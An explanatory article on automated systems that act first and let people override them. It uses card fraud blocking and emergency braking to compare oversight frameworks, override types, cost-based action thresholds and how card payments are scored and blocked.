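# Automated decisions that act first and can be overridden: card fraud blocking and emergency braking

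## What it means for a machine to act first and a person to override it

In a human-over-the-loop system, a machine acts without waiting for approval, while a person supervises and can stop, reverse or adjust what it does. Many writers call this human-on-the-loop. Banks use it when they block payment cards on suspicion of fraud. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car without the driver when it predicts an imminent collision, is a less clear example.

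In April 2025, a customer of the British bank Halifax described having a card blocked in *card blocked when travelling*, a thread on a consumer forum. A purchase at Dubai airport went through, but the bank blocked the ones that followed and sent a text message asking whether they were genuine. The customer confirmed by text, and the card worked again. Other banks follow the same order. According to *Fraud alert messages*, a customer guide from Nationwide, the British building society blocks the card first, then asks the customer by app, text or automated call, and restores the card within minutes of a confirmation.

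In the car, the order is the same but the time is far shorter. When traffic ahead stops while the driver is looking elsewhere, sensors detect the shrinking gap, software predicts a crash, and the car brakes before the driver's foot reaches the pedal. Automatic emergency braking is now close to universal on new vehicles in the United States. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have completed a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the country.

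### In, over and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have an especially long history in the debate over autonomous weapons. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) brought the terms into general guidance for companies. It released a voluntary framework in January 2019 and a second edition, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a year later. The framework distinguishes three positions a person can have in relation to the loop.

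- **Human-in-the-loop.** The system only recommends, and nothing happens until a person gives the command. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition, and who makes the final decision on both.
- **Human-over-the-loop.** The person monitors the system and can take over when something unexpected or undesirable happens. The person can also adjust the system's parameters while it runs. PDPC's example is satellite navigation: a driver who meets congestion can alter the parameters during the trip without having to reprogram the route.
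- **Human-out-of-the-loop.** The system has full control and no person can override its decisions. PDPC's example is software that suggests products to shoppers on the basis of their demographic and behavioural profiles.

The navigation example is not very good, because the driver picks from several routes the device offers and also turns the wheel, so the car goes nowhere without a person's decision. The example does show that a supervisor can intervene by changing settings, without overruling any particular result.

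PDPC proposes that companies choose among the three using a grid of the probability and severity of harm. An online shop that recommends the wrong food product does little harm, since the customer still decides whether to buy, so under the grid, the company would leave people out of the loop. The second edition made explicit that other factors also count, including whether the harm is reversible, whether the people affected can obtain recourse, and whether it is operationally feasible for a person to take part in the decision. PDPC regards prior human approval as unfeasible in high-speed financial trading and impractical in driverless vehicles. For safety-critical systems, it nevertheless advises that a person be able to assume control, or that the system shut down safely where human control is impossible. A company following this advice can therefore give up prior approval while keeping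 the power to intervene.

When there are too many decisions for people to approve each one first, the choice between letting people override them and leaving people out of the loop can depend on the stakes. Grab, a ride-hailing company that PDPC uses as an illustration, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute, so staff could not review each one first. Grab also judged that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life, so an override seemed unnecessary. It left people out of the loop altogether, but continues to review how the model performs.

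### Ten levels of automation

A much older scale divides the same ground more finely. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles, and especially their manipulators and sensors, with different degrees of automation. They ranked the possible divisions of labour between operator and computer in ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. Up to level 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down or suggests one, and the person still acts. Then come the levels at which action passes to the machine, in the wording that Sheridan later adopted with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens:

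| Level | What the computer does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action has already happened |

Above level 7, the computer reports less to the person at each level. At level 8 it reports only on request, at level 9 only when its program selects something to report, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

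A card block is at level 7, because the bank blocks the card and then sends the message. Emergency braking is roughly at level 7 too, although the driver learns of it by feeling the car slow down. The levels describe who acts and what the person is told, but not whether anyone can undo the action afterwards. A machine that shreds a document and then reports it is also at level 7, but a person can't override the shredding as they can a card block, which the bank lifts on request.

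### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux criticize the scale for a different reason. It presents the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment of machine authority, when in their view the person's role changes in kind. At level 5, the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution. From level 6, the process can run without the person and produces a decision by default, though the person can prevent, modify or redirect it.

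If the person supervising a system falls asleep, a system that needs approval before it acts will stop, while one that acts first and can be overridden will carry on as before, with only the chance to correct it lost.

The distinction is causal, so it does not depend on how hard the person thinks. An official who must click "approve" on every case is a gate even if the official never reads one. Baum and Laux conclude that such a person can be in the loop and still provide no real oversight, while a well-prepared supervisor outside it may provide a good deal. Laws that demand human oversight generally require that kind of preparation as well as a person in the right place. Baum and Laux also consider a supervisor who watches closely and decides not to intervene. That choice does not change the decision, but it still matters because the supervisor would have stopped a bad one.

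Whether someone is a gate or a switch also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux give the example of an automated car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes but picks its own route around traffic. Its occupant is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. With bank cards, the customer takes on the two roles in turn. When the bank first blocks the card, the customer is at most a switch, since the block takes effect whether or not the customer does anything. The customer then becomes a gate, because a payment that needed no extra approval before the block now does. At Nationwide, the customer has two hours to answer the alert in the app, after which Nationwide sends text messages instead. The card stays blocked until the customer responds, so a customer whose phone is switched off has no working card, even if the purchase was legitimate.

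### Three ways to override

An override is an action by a person that changes what an automated system does or has done. There are three kinds, and a system may allow one without the others.

The first is to interrupt an action under way, as when an operator presses a stop button while a machine is moving. This requires a person who is present, attentive and quick enough to act.

A person can also reverse an action after it has taken effect, as the Halifax customer did by answering the text. Speed matters less here, because the action can still be undone later, but the person has to know that it happened and be able to reach whoever can undo it. Reversal may also be incomplete. A decline refuses a single payment, while a block stops the card from being used until the bank lifts it. Nationwide can lift a block, but a customer whose payment it declined has to make that payment again.

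The third kind changes the settings that will govern later cases. A bank's staff might set the system to treat purchases at a certain airport as less suspicious. This doesn't help a traveller whose card the system has already blocked, but it may prevent blocks for later travellers.

Baum and Laux similarly sort interventions by timing. A synchronous supervisor can step in before a decision takes effect. An asynchronous one reviews logs every day or week and adjusts the system's future behaviour, and an anticipatory one sets limits before the system operates. They use emergency braking as a boundary case. It happens too fast for a person to correct in real time, so the driver is not meaningfully a synchronous supervisor, but a person who can adjust the system's sensitivity in advance still has anticipatory control. Their brief treatment understates how hard it is to determine what a driver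 can do once the brakes are on.

Their scheme has no separate category for reversing a particular decision after it has taken effect, which is the override that matters most to a cardholder. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a German catalogue for auditing AI systems, includes fraud detectors among its examples of human-on-the-loop systems, along with email spam filters and automated lending decisions, but only if people can override the detectors' decisions afterwards. Otherwise, it classifies them as human-out-of-the-loop.

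The same fraud software can belong to either category, depending on whether customers can phone someone with the authority to lift a block. A bank could therefore take its customers out of the loop without changing the software, by closing the phone line and ignoring their replies.

Different people may be able to override the machine's decision. A cardholder can get a block lifted but cannot adjust the bank's fraud model. The bank's staff can do both, though they know less than the cardholder about whether the purchase was genuine.

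### Two kinds of error

The system can be wrong in two ways. A false positive occurs when it acts without a real threat, such as when a bank blocks a legitimate purchase or a car brakes with nothing in its way. A false negative occurs when it fails to act on a real threat, such as when a thief's payment goes through or a car hits the one ahead.

People can override only false positives, because a false negative involves no automated action to stop or reverse. The person affected by a false positive is also usually annoyed enough to ask for help, whereas a false negative often produces no message. When the system misses a fraud, the cardholder may find the theft on a statement weeks later, and when it misses a hazard, the driver has to brake unaided.

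A false positive can be a reasonable decision given the information available at the time. In 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, ruled on a complaint from a Halifax customer whose credit card the bank had declined at a restaurant abroad. The payment was genuine, so the decline was a false positive. The ombudsman still found that Halifax had acted fairly, because its fraud systems had flagged the payment and it had tried to verify the purchase by text and phone, which the decision calls "a fairly typical process".

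Which error is more common depends partly on the action threshold, the estimated probability of a threat above which the system acts. Suppose a bank's software estimates the probability of fraud for five payments at 2%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, and the payments at 30% and 90% are fraudulent. With a threshold of 80%, the bank blocks only the last payment, so it blocks no honest ones but misses one fraud. With a threshold of 20%, it blocks the last three, which catches both frauds but also blocks one honest payment. No threshold gets all five right, because the honest payment at 60% scored higher than the fraudulent one at 30%. Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other, and only better estimates could eliminate both.

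Someone has to decide how many false positives are acceptable to avoid a false negative. Suade Labs, a company in PDPC's framework that sells regulatory software to financial institutions, tunes its model by default to favour false positives over false negatives. When it found in its own research that some users preferred the opposite, it kept people over the loop for the tuning, so that the model could suit either preference. This is an override of the third kind, applied to the balance between the two types of error.

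### Four conditions for acting first

Whether a machine should act before a person has approved depends on four conditions:

1. **High frequency.** Decisions come too often for people to review each one beforehand.
2. **Time-critical harm.** The harm would arrive faster than a person could respond.
3. **Easy reversibility.** Someone can undo a wrong action quickly and at little cost.
4. **Clear outcomes.** It later becomes clear whether the action was right.

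Parts of this list also appear in the guidance on human involvement. Grab's trip allocations are an example of the first condition. Hobbs and Li (2023) describe the second in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, where they recommend a supervisory role for people when human decisions may not be fast enough and not every decision needs approval. They would keep a person in the loop for tasks with long gaps between decisions, such as planning a trajectory. Reversibility is one of PDPC's additional factors. PDPC does not list clear outcomes, but setting a sensible action threshold requires knowing how earlier decisions turned out.

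The conditions are based on how much harm comes from waiting for a person and how much comes from a wrong decision. Each condition is a matter of degree, and two actions by the same system can meet it to different extents. A bank can lift a card block in minutes, but the Halifax customer with the unpaid restaurant bill had to go back to the hotel for another way to pay.

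## When acting first costs less than waiting for a person

A bank that blocks cards on suspicion accepts some wrongful blocks in return for stopping some thefts. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the probability *p* that the threat is real, the harm *L* that acting prevents, and the harm *C* that remains after someone reverses a wrongful action. *C* is rarely zero, because a customer whose card works again within minutes may still have lost a purchase and spent time answering messages.

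A hypothetical payment has a 5% chance (*p*) of being fraudulent. Blocking the card saves £400 (*L*) if the payment is fraudulent and costs £15 (*C*) if it is legitimate. The expected cost of a choice is its average cost over many such payments. Blocking the card has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, or 0.95 × £15 = £14.25, while doing nothing has an expected cost of *pL*, or 0.05 × £400 = £20. Blocking is therefore cheaper, even though 19 in 20 of these payments are legitimate.

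The two choices cost the same when (1 − *p*)*C* = *pL*. Solving for *p* gives the action threshold, so acting beats doing nothing when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

In the example the threshold is 15/415, or 3.6%. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a wrongful action costing £1,500 and a harm of £40,000 would give the same figure. A threshold of 50%, under which the machine acts when it is more likely to be right than wrong, makes sense only if a wrongful action costs as much as the harm it could have prevented.

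### Asking a person first

The bank could also ask a reviewer before doing anything, which would put a person in the loop. The review costs *r*, here £3. While the reviewer is working, a share *d* of the harm may already occur. The reviewer may also fail to recognize a real threat, with probability *m*. The expected cost of waiting is then

*r* + *pL*[*d* + (1 − *d*)*m*]

The term in brackets is the share of the harm that the bank fails to prevent. The bank loses *d* whatever the reviewer decides, and the rest if the reviewer misses the threat.

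If the thief has spent all the money before anyone answers, *d* is 1 and waiting costs £3 + £20 = £23. That is more than doing nothing would cost, because the bank pays for an answer that comes too late. If nothing is lost by waiting, *d* is 0. With a reviewer who misses one fraud in ten, waiting then costs £3 + £2 = £5, about a third of the cost of acting first. The stakes and the probability of fraud are the same in both cases. With this reviewer, acting first costs less than waiting once about 51% of the harm happens before the answer arrives.

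A bank can sometimes reduce *d* to zero by holding the payment until the reviewer has looked at it. The hold is still an automated action taken before a person decides, though it is milder than a block. It also makes honest customers wait, and if each of them loses £2 worth of time, the hold adds £1.90 to the expected cost.

The formula for waiting assumes that the reviewer never approves a block on an honest payment. If the reviewer does so with probability *f*, waiting costs an extra (1 − *p*)*fC*. At *f* = 10% this is £1.43, which raises the cost of waiting from £5 to £6.43, still well below the cost of acting first. A reviewer who approves every block, like the official described earlier, misses no frauds but prevents no wrongful blocks, so waiting costs as much as acting first, plus the review and any harm from the delay. Even with no harm from delay, the total is £17.25, which is more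 than the cost of having no approval step.

Reviewers who do read the cases may also add less than their position suggests. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to measure how much a person contributes to the outcomes of a partly automated system. It reports that the contribution is often small even when designers give the person a major role. One cause is that the person may get all the relevant information from the machine and have no independent way to check it. A fraud reviewer who sees only the software's score would be in this position unless they could phone the cardholder.

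The reviewer's error rates also depend on the machine's settings. Alarms are usually set to give the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of automated alarms that people check, finds that this setting does not give the best performance from the machine and the person together. A bank that changes how many payments it sends for review therefore cannot assume that *m* will stay at 10%.

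### What each condition changes

Three of the four conditions for acting first each correspond to a term in these formulas. The fourth, clear outcomes, affects how accurately anyone can estimate those terms.

| Condition | What it affects | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | *r*, and whether enough reviewers exist | With *d* = 0, acting is cheaper than waiting once a review costs more than £12.25 |
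| Time-critical harm | *d* | Waiting costs £5 when *d* = 0 and £23 when *d* = 1 |
| Easy reversibility | *C* | Raising *C* from £15 to £150 raises the threshold from 3.6% to 27% |
| Clear outcomes | The accuracy of *p* and the other estimates | If *p* is really 2%, acting costs £14.70 and doing nothing costs £8 |

No single condition is necessary. An action that nobody can undo, such as emergency braking, may still be worth taking if it prevents much more harm than it causes. Being easy to reverse is also not enough to justify acting first. In the example, the bank can easily lift a block, but it should still ask a person first if a reviewer is available and waiting does no harm.

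### Too many decisions to review

The calculation so far covers one payment at a time and assumes that someone is free to review it. If a payment network handles 10 million payments a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take 20 million minutes, or about 41,700 eight-hour shifts, every day. At £3 a review, this would cost £30 million a day.

Grab allocates 5,000 trips a minute. If a person took two minutes to review each allocation, Grab would need 10,000 people reviewing at all times. According to PDPC, Grab also considered how much less efficient and more expensive such reviews would make the service for its customers.

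When there are too many cases for people to review them all, that alone does not justify acting first on the suspicious ones. If the payment network's software sent only the most suspicious payment in every thousand to a person, the reviews would take about 42 shifts a day, which a large bank could staff. For those payments, the choice between blocking first and asking a person first would again depend on how soon the harm would happen and how easily the bank could undo a block.

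Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, call the need for scale perhaps the strongest motivation for automation. They list some compromises, in which people and the AI divide the cases, people set rules for the AI to follow, or people decide on whole batches. Under each, some cases still go through without a person looking at them individually. In the example, that would be 9,990,000 payments a day.

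### Act, ask or do nothing

Automation researchers worked out the main parts of this comparison well before the current interest in AI oversight. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses how often each misses failures and raises false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the losses from wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones. The task goes to whichever has the higher expected value.

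Applying the criterion to the bank shows that the better detector can still be the wrong choice. Suppose the software misses 20% of frauds and wrongly blocks 4% of honest payments, while a person misses 10% and wrongly blocks 2%. The software's errors cost an average of £4.57 per payment and the person's cost £2.29. The person's review therefore saves £2.28 in errors, but it costs £3. Sheridan and Parasuraman's list of inputs includes neither the price of the person's time nor the harm that occurs while the person decides. A comparison between acting and waiting has to include both.

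*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats asking the user as a separate option. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing. Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, and the program chose the option with the highest expected value.

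In his analysis, a needless question usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action, but when the user does want the action, doing it immediately is better than asking first. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the action is intermediate, which creates two thresholds instead of one. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

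The bank's figures give the same pattern. If nothing is lost by waiting and the reviewer misses one fraud in ten, the bank should do nothing when the probability of fraud is below 0.8%, ask a person when it is between 0.8% and 21.8%, and block the card at once when it is higher. Skipping the reviewer at high probabilities makes sense even when there is plenty of time, because fewer of the payments are honest and the frauds the reviewer would miss cost more than the wrongful blocks a review would avoid.

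As harm arrives faster, the range of probabilities in which asking is best narrows. Once about 77% of the harm occurs before the person answers, asking is not the cheapest option at any probability. The bank then chooses only between acting and doing nothing, with the original threshold of 3.6%.

Horvitz also pointed out that the thresholds should change with the circumstances. An interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require a higher probability before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, so the program should act at a lower probability. A designer can also reduce the harm from wrong guesses. Horvitz recommended giving users an easy way to stop an automated service, and LookOut withdrew with an apologetic gesture if the user ignored its question. A bank that makes blocks easier to lift also reduces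 *C*, which justifies a lower threshold.

### When control should pass to the machine

In the bank example *d* is fixed, but in a moving vehicle it can change from one second to the next. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes a mathematical model of an aircraft whose engine fails during takeoff. Under the standard rule, the pilot should abort the takeoff if the aircraft is still below a speed called V1, and otherwise continue and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to stop.

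The model includes false engine alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and the consequences of wrong or late decisions. Inagaki proved that under these assumptions neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation. In the terms used here, *d* rises as the aircraft gains speed, because each moment of hesitation reduces the chance of stopping safely by a larger amount.

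One alternative is to help the pilot decide faster. Pilots normally see "Engine failure", which means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so they have to interpret the message under pressure. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. When he and his colleagues tested this, decisions were less accurate with the better display alone than when authority was transferred between pilot and computer.

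Transfers of this kind conflict with a principle called human-centred automation, under which a person must always keep final authority over the machine. Inagaki thinks the principle is reasonable but should not always hold. He cites the engineer William Rouse's argument that people who most need an automated aid are likely to have the least attention to spare for instructing it. For example, a driver who has not noticed that traffic has stopped cannot approve emergency braking.

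Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared automatic braking with warning the driver when the vehicle ahead slows sharply and the driver has not braked. Both require the computer to recognize the danger and the driver's inaction, but a warning prevents an accident only if the driver also responds correctly and in time. If the computer recognizes 95% of dangers and 99% of inactive drivers, braking prevents 94% of accidents in their model. Warnings prevent only 66% if drivers respond successfully to 70% of them.

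In the model, unjustified warnings and unjustified braking are equally likely because both result from the same mistakes by the computer. A false warning may make the driver distrust the system, while unjustified braking may cause the car behind to hit the vehicle. Acting therefore has a higher *C* than warning, but it also prevents more harm.

The computer could make fewer mistakes by collecting data for longer before it intervenes, but Inagaki and Sheridan note that a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. A system that brakes by itself does not need to leave time for the driver to react, so it can use some of that time to improve its estimate of the probability *p*. The basic formula leaves out this advantage of acting without approval because it takes *p* as given.

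Some systems give the person the first chance to respond and act only if the person does not. Inagaki's example is a system for combat aircraft that predicts a collision with the ground and warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does not respond, the computer takes control and pulls up itself. The system can wait for the pilot because little is lost by waiting until shortly before the last moment when the aircraft can still climb away.

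A system can take control and still let the person override it. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) distinguishes "soft protection", which the driver can override, from "hard protection", which the driver cannot. Drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, even though it may fail to prevent some of their errors.

### Grading actions instead of pricing them

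Costs and probabilities are often hard to estimate, and a recent proposal for software security avoids calculating them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets the highest permissible level of automation for an action by grading five properties:

- **Consequence:** how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether someone can undo the action, and how quickly.
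- **Time-criticality:** how the time available compares with the time a competent person needs for a review.
- **Verifiability:** whether an independent check exists for what the machine has done.
- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the information the machine uses, or whether the action alters the machine's own safeguards.

Of the five levels, Ghanem's bounded autonomy corresponds to human-over-the-loop. The machine acts within limits that an accountable person has set in advance, and people can veto or halt its actions and audit a sample afterwards. In general, an action qualifies if there is too little time to review it and it is easy to reverse or verify. One example is blocking a suspicious source of internet traffic for a period that ends automatically. The machine may not act outside the limits without approval, even when there is no time to get it.

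Ghanem considers reversibility the most important property because it "converts an error into a cost". For the same reason, *C* in the threshold formula is the cost that remains after reversal. Time-criticality corresponds to *d*. Verifiability overlaps with clear outcomes but is not quite the same. An independent test might approve a software repair before anyone uses it, whereas a bank may learn only weeks later whether a payment was fraudulent.

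Frequency is not one of the five properties, though Ghanem accepts it as a reason for more automation when the volume would turn careful review into rubber-stamping. Adversarial exposure has no counterpart among the four conditions. Emergency braking normally has no adversary, but card thieves can change their behaviour to look like honest customers, which makes past estimates of *p* less reliable.

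Ghanem's rule differs from the cost comparison mainly because none of its five properties measures the harm that the action would prevent. Suppose a machine could take an irreversible and hard-to-verify action that costs £1,500 when wrong and prevents a loss of £40,000 when right. If there were no time to ask, the cost comparison would support acting whenever the probability of being right was above 3.6%, while Ghanem's rule would forbid it. The rule is safer where nobody can trust the probabilities, and an organization using it doesn't have to price every action. But it can also forbid a machine from preventing a disaster because intervening might do a smaller, irreversible harm.

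### Objections to the calculation

The formula includes all costs, no matter who bears them. A bank that refunds its customers bears the £400 fraud, but most of the £15 cost of a wrongful block falls on the cardholder. If the bank counts only £2 of that £15, its threshold falls from 3.6% to 0.5%, and it will block many payments that it would let through if it counted the full £15. Unjustified braking can hurt the people in the car behind, who have no say in how the system is set.

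One reply is to let the people affected choose the settings. LookOut's users could specify the value of each outcome or set the two thresholds directly. That worked because the same person received the help and suffered the interruptions. Cardholders who know that the bank will refund any fraud have the opposite incentive to the bank, and may set the threshold too high. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a threshold that either side sets alone, but a weaker reason to reject the formula, which works if someone includes all the costs. Rules that make banks pay for wrongful blocks could push them to do so. Even then, the threshold with the lowest total cost may be unfair if it repeatedly blocks the same honest customers.

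The probabilities may also be wrong. A model is well calibrated if about 5% of the payments it scores at 5% turn out to be fraudulent. If only 2% are, the bank in the example will block cards when doing nothing would have been £6.70 cheaper per payment. With a threshold as low as 3.6%, an error of a few percentage points is enough to reverse the decision. Low thresholds are typical where failing to act does much more harm than acting wrongly, so this problem affects many of the cases where acting first looks most attractive.

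In the formula's defence, an error in the probability estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across the threshold. The bank should block the card whether the true probability is 40% or 60%. Mistakes are common close to the threshold but fairly cheap, because the two choices differ in expected cost by only £4.15 for each percentage point from it. The bank can also compare its estimates with what later happened, if it finds out. As Horvitz observed, anyone who sets a threshold directly, without putting numbers on the outcomes, is still implicitly making assumptions about their value. For example, a bank that blocks only above 50% is behaving as if a wrongful block were as bad as a fraud.

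The hardest objection to answer is that an average can hide rare, severe harm. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 wrongful blocks cost £5 each and the last one costs £10,005, perhaps because it leaves a traveller unable to pay for urgent medical treatment. The average is still £15, so the threshold is still 3.6%. For that traveller alone, the threshold would be 96%. If the bank can recognize such cases in advance, it should require much stronger evidence before blocking the card.

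An automated system often cannot recognize the rare cases that lead to disaster. It may then be reasonable to limit the worst outcome, even if this raises the average loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value, and Ghanem's requirement that an accountable person set limits in advance is another way to contain rare disasters. Irons and colleagues cite earlier advice to keep decision automation at low or moderate levels when the stakes are high, because a person who suddenly has to take over from a failed system may not understand the situation.

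Concern about the worst outcome can also be a reason to act first. In the bank example, the rare disaster comes from a wrongful block, but in a car it may come from failing to brake. A driver who has not seen the stopped traffic ahead may die while the system waits for permission.

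## How a card payment is scored and blocked

The examples so far assumed that the bank already knew the probability of fraud. In practice, the bank has to estimate it for each payment, often while the customer waits at a till. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, people made about 111 billion payments in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU and a few neighbouring countries. That is an average of about 3,500 payments a second, so card payments meet the high-frequency condition.

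### Five layers of checks

*Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook *Fraud Detection Handbook*, divides a typical system into five layers. Suppose a customer pays by card in a London shop.

The shop's terminal sends a request to a server at the company that issued the card, usually a bank. The server checks that the card is active, that the account has enough money and that the payment is within the spending limit. If the customer entered a PIN, the server also checks the PIN and the number of attempts. These ordinary security checks don't estimate how likely fraud is.

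The system next applies transaction-blocking rules, which are if-then statements that fraud investigators write by hand. For example, a rule might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website. The rules use only the information in the request and ignore the cardholder's history, which keeps them fast. They have to be very precise, because each mistake turns away an honest customer. They decline only the single payment and leave the card working.

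If the payment passes both layers, the bank authorizes it and the customer leaves with the goods. The bank then adds information about the cardholder's past purchases, and a set of scoring rules and a trained model each give the payment a fraud score. These scores come too late to refuse the payment, but soon enough to block the card before the next one.

| Layer | When it runs | What it can do |
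|---|---|---|
| Terminal checks | Within milliseconds, before authorization | Decline the payment |
| Transaction-blocking rules | Within milliseconds, before authorization | Decline the payment |
| Scoring rules | Just after authorization | Lead to a block on the card |
| Trained model | Just after authorization | Lead to a block on the card |
| Investigators | Later | Check alerts with cardholders and rewrite the rules |

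Investigators see each suspicious payment with its score, phone the cardholder and label the payment genuine or fraudulent. They usually also check other recent payments on a compromised card. The work is slow, so they can handle only a few alerts a day. Some newer systems therefore skip the investigators when a score is very high and text the cardholder. The handbook advises caution because this could damage customers' trust.

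### What goes into a score

A payment request contains little more than the amount, the time, the place and the merchant. A £300 purchase at an electronics shop is normal for some people and strange for others, so the bank calculates further inputs, called features, from the card's history. For the payment in London, the model might receive:

- amount: £300
- the cardholder's average purchase: £28
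- payments already made that day: 6
- time since the last purchase: 4 minutes
- earlier purchases from this merchant: none

The model turns this list into one number, the estimated probability that the payment is fraudulent. During training, software adjusts the model until it tends to give higher scores to past payments that investigators or cardholders labelled fraudulent than to the rest. The model can therefore pick up combinations of features that no investigator has thought of, but investigators can't read or edit it as they can a rule.

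Payment processors, which handle card payments for shops, can calculate features that a single shop could not. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms* reports that Stripe, one such processor, uses hundreds of features, most of them calculated across its whole network. For example, Stripe counts how many different cards have been used from the same internet address, since a high count may mean that someone is testing stolen cards.

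A scoring rule also produces a number, but an investigator chooses that number. The handbook's example assigns a score of 0.95 if the previous purchase was on a different continent less than an hour earlier. Suppose someone uses the card in London at noon and in Bangkok at 12:40. Nobody could make that journey in 40 minutes, so at least one of the purchases is probably fraudulent. The Bangkok payment may still succeed, because the rule runs after authorization. The bank then blocks the card, and a third purchase at 12:45 fails. The Halifax customer in Dubai experienced the same sequence, although it isn't clear what triggered that block.

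The rule can also catch honest people. Someone who buys lunch in Singapore and orders a book from an American website within an hour has made purchases on two continents. A model that also receives the type of purchase could learn to distinguish this from fraud. Scoring rules also catch only the tricks that investigators already know about, and two experts may choose different scores for the same pattern.

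### Scoring before authorization

If a payment is scored only after it is authorized, the thief keeps whatever the first payment bought. Some companies avoid this by running the trained model before they answer the payment request. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the payments company Ant International.

When a card payment arrives, one program collects its features and retrieves the recent histories of the user, the card and the device. Retrieving the histories typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The model then calculates a score, which takes 47 milliseconds on average. Another program combines the score with Ant's current rules and returns a decision. This must all finish within 250 milliseconds, which leaves no time to ask an investigator. Ant saves time by summarizing each user's connections to other users in advance, so the system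 only has to look up the summary.

Several companies may screen the same payment. Payments that Stripe itself blocks never reach the card issuer, according to *Acceptance analytics*, Stripe's guide for businesses. These count as declines in this report because the card still works elsewhere. A cardholder who phones the bank about one may find that the bank has no decision to reverse. Card networks can also decide in the bank's place. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Visa service that approves or declines payments when the issuing bank is unavailable.

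### From a score to an action

The bank must still decide how to act on a score of 0.3. *Designing fraud-prevention systems that keep analysts in the loop* (jospablo777, 2026) recommends a separate policy layer that turns scores into actions. The policy can account for legal requirements or the number of analysts available, and staff can change it without retraining the model.

Stripe's *Payment fraud detection* describes a policy in which a business refuses payments above one score and asks for proof of identity in a range below it. A bank that can also block cards might use four bands. The numbers here are only an illustration:

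- **Below 0.02:** approve the payment.
- **0.02 to 0.2:** ask the cardholder for proof of identity.
- **0.2 to 0.6:** decline the payment.
- **Above 0.6:** decline the payment and block the card.

In the second band, the cardholder is in the loop because the payment waits for an answer, which is the middle option in Horvitz's analysis. For online purchases, the usual method is 3D Secure, in which the card issuer asks the shopper to confirm the payment, for example with a one-time passcode. However, the person who answers may be the thief. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, describes criminals tricking people into revealing their passcodes.

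After a decline, a thief can try the same card at another shop. A block prevents this.

### How common card fraud is

In the EEA, about 17.06 million of the 111.05 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, which is 0.015%, or one in 6,500. Fraud made up 0.033% of the value of card payments, or €1.3 billion. Remote payments, such as online purchases, were only 18% of card payments but about 83% of the fraud. Their fraud rate was 0.068%, compared with 0.003% for payments in person. The EBA and ECB found that fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the EEA than for domestic payments, which gives banks a reason to be suspicious of foreign purchases. In the first half of 2025, the number of fraudulent card payments in the euro area was about the same as a year earlier, according to Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026).

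British card fraud losses were £594.9 million in 2025, almost the same as in 2024 and about 5.7p for every £100 spent. The number of cases rose by 11% to 3.78 million, and the average loss was £158, down from £410 in 2015. UK Finance counts each defrauded card as one case, however many payments the thief made, and leaves out failed attempts, so its case numbers can't be turned into a fraud rate per payment.

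Debit card fraud is more common in the United States. In 2023, fraud losses on debit cards from large issuers were $17.63 per $10,000 spent, more than twice the 2011 rate, according to the Federal Reserve Board's December 2025 report, *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. About 0.12% of payments on dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, were fraudulent. The share was 1.12% on prepaid cards.

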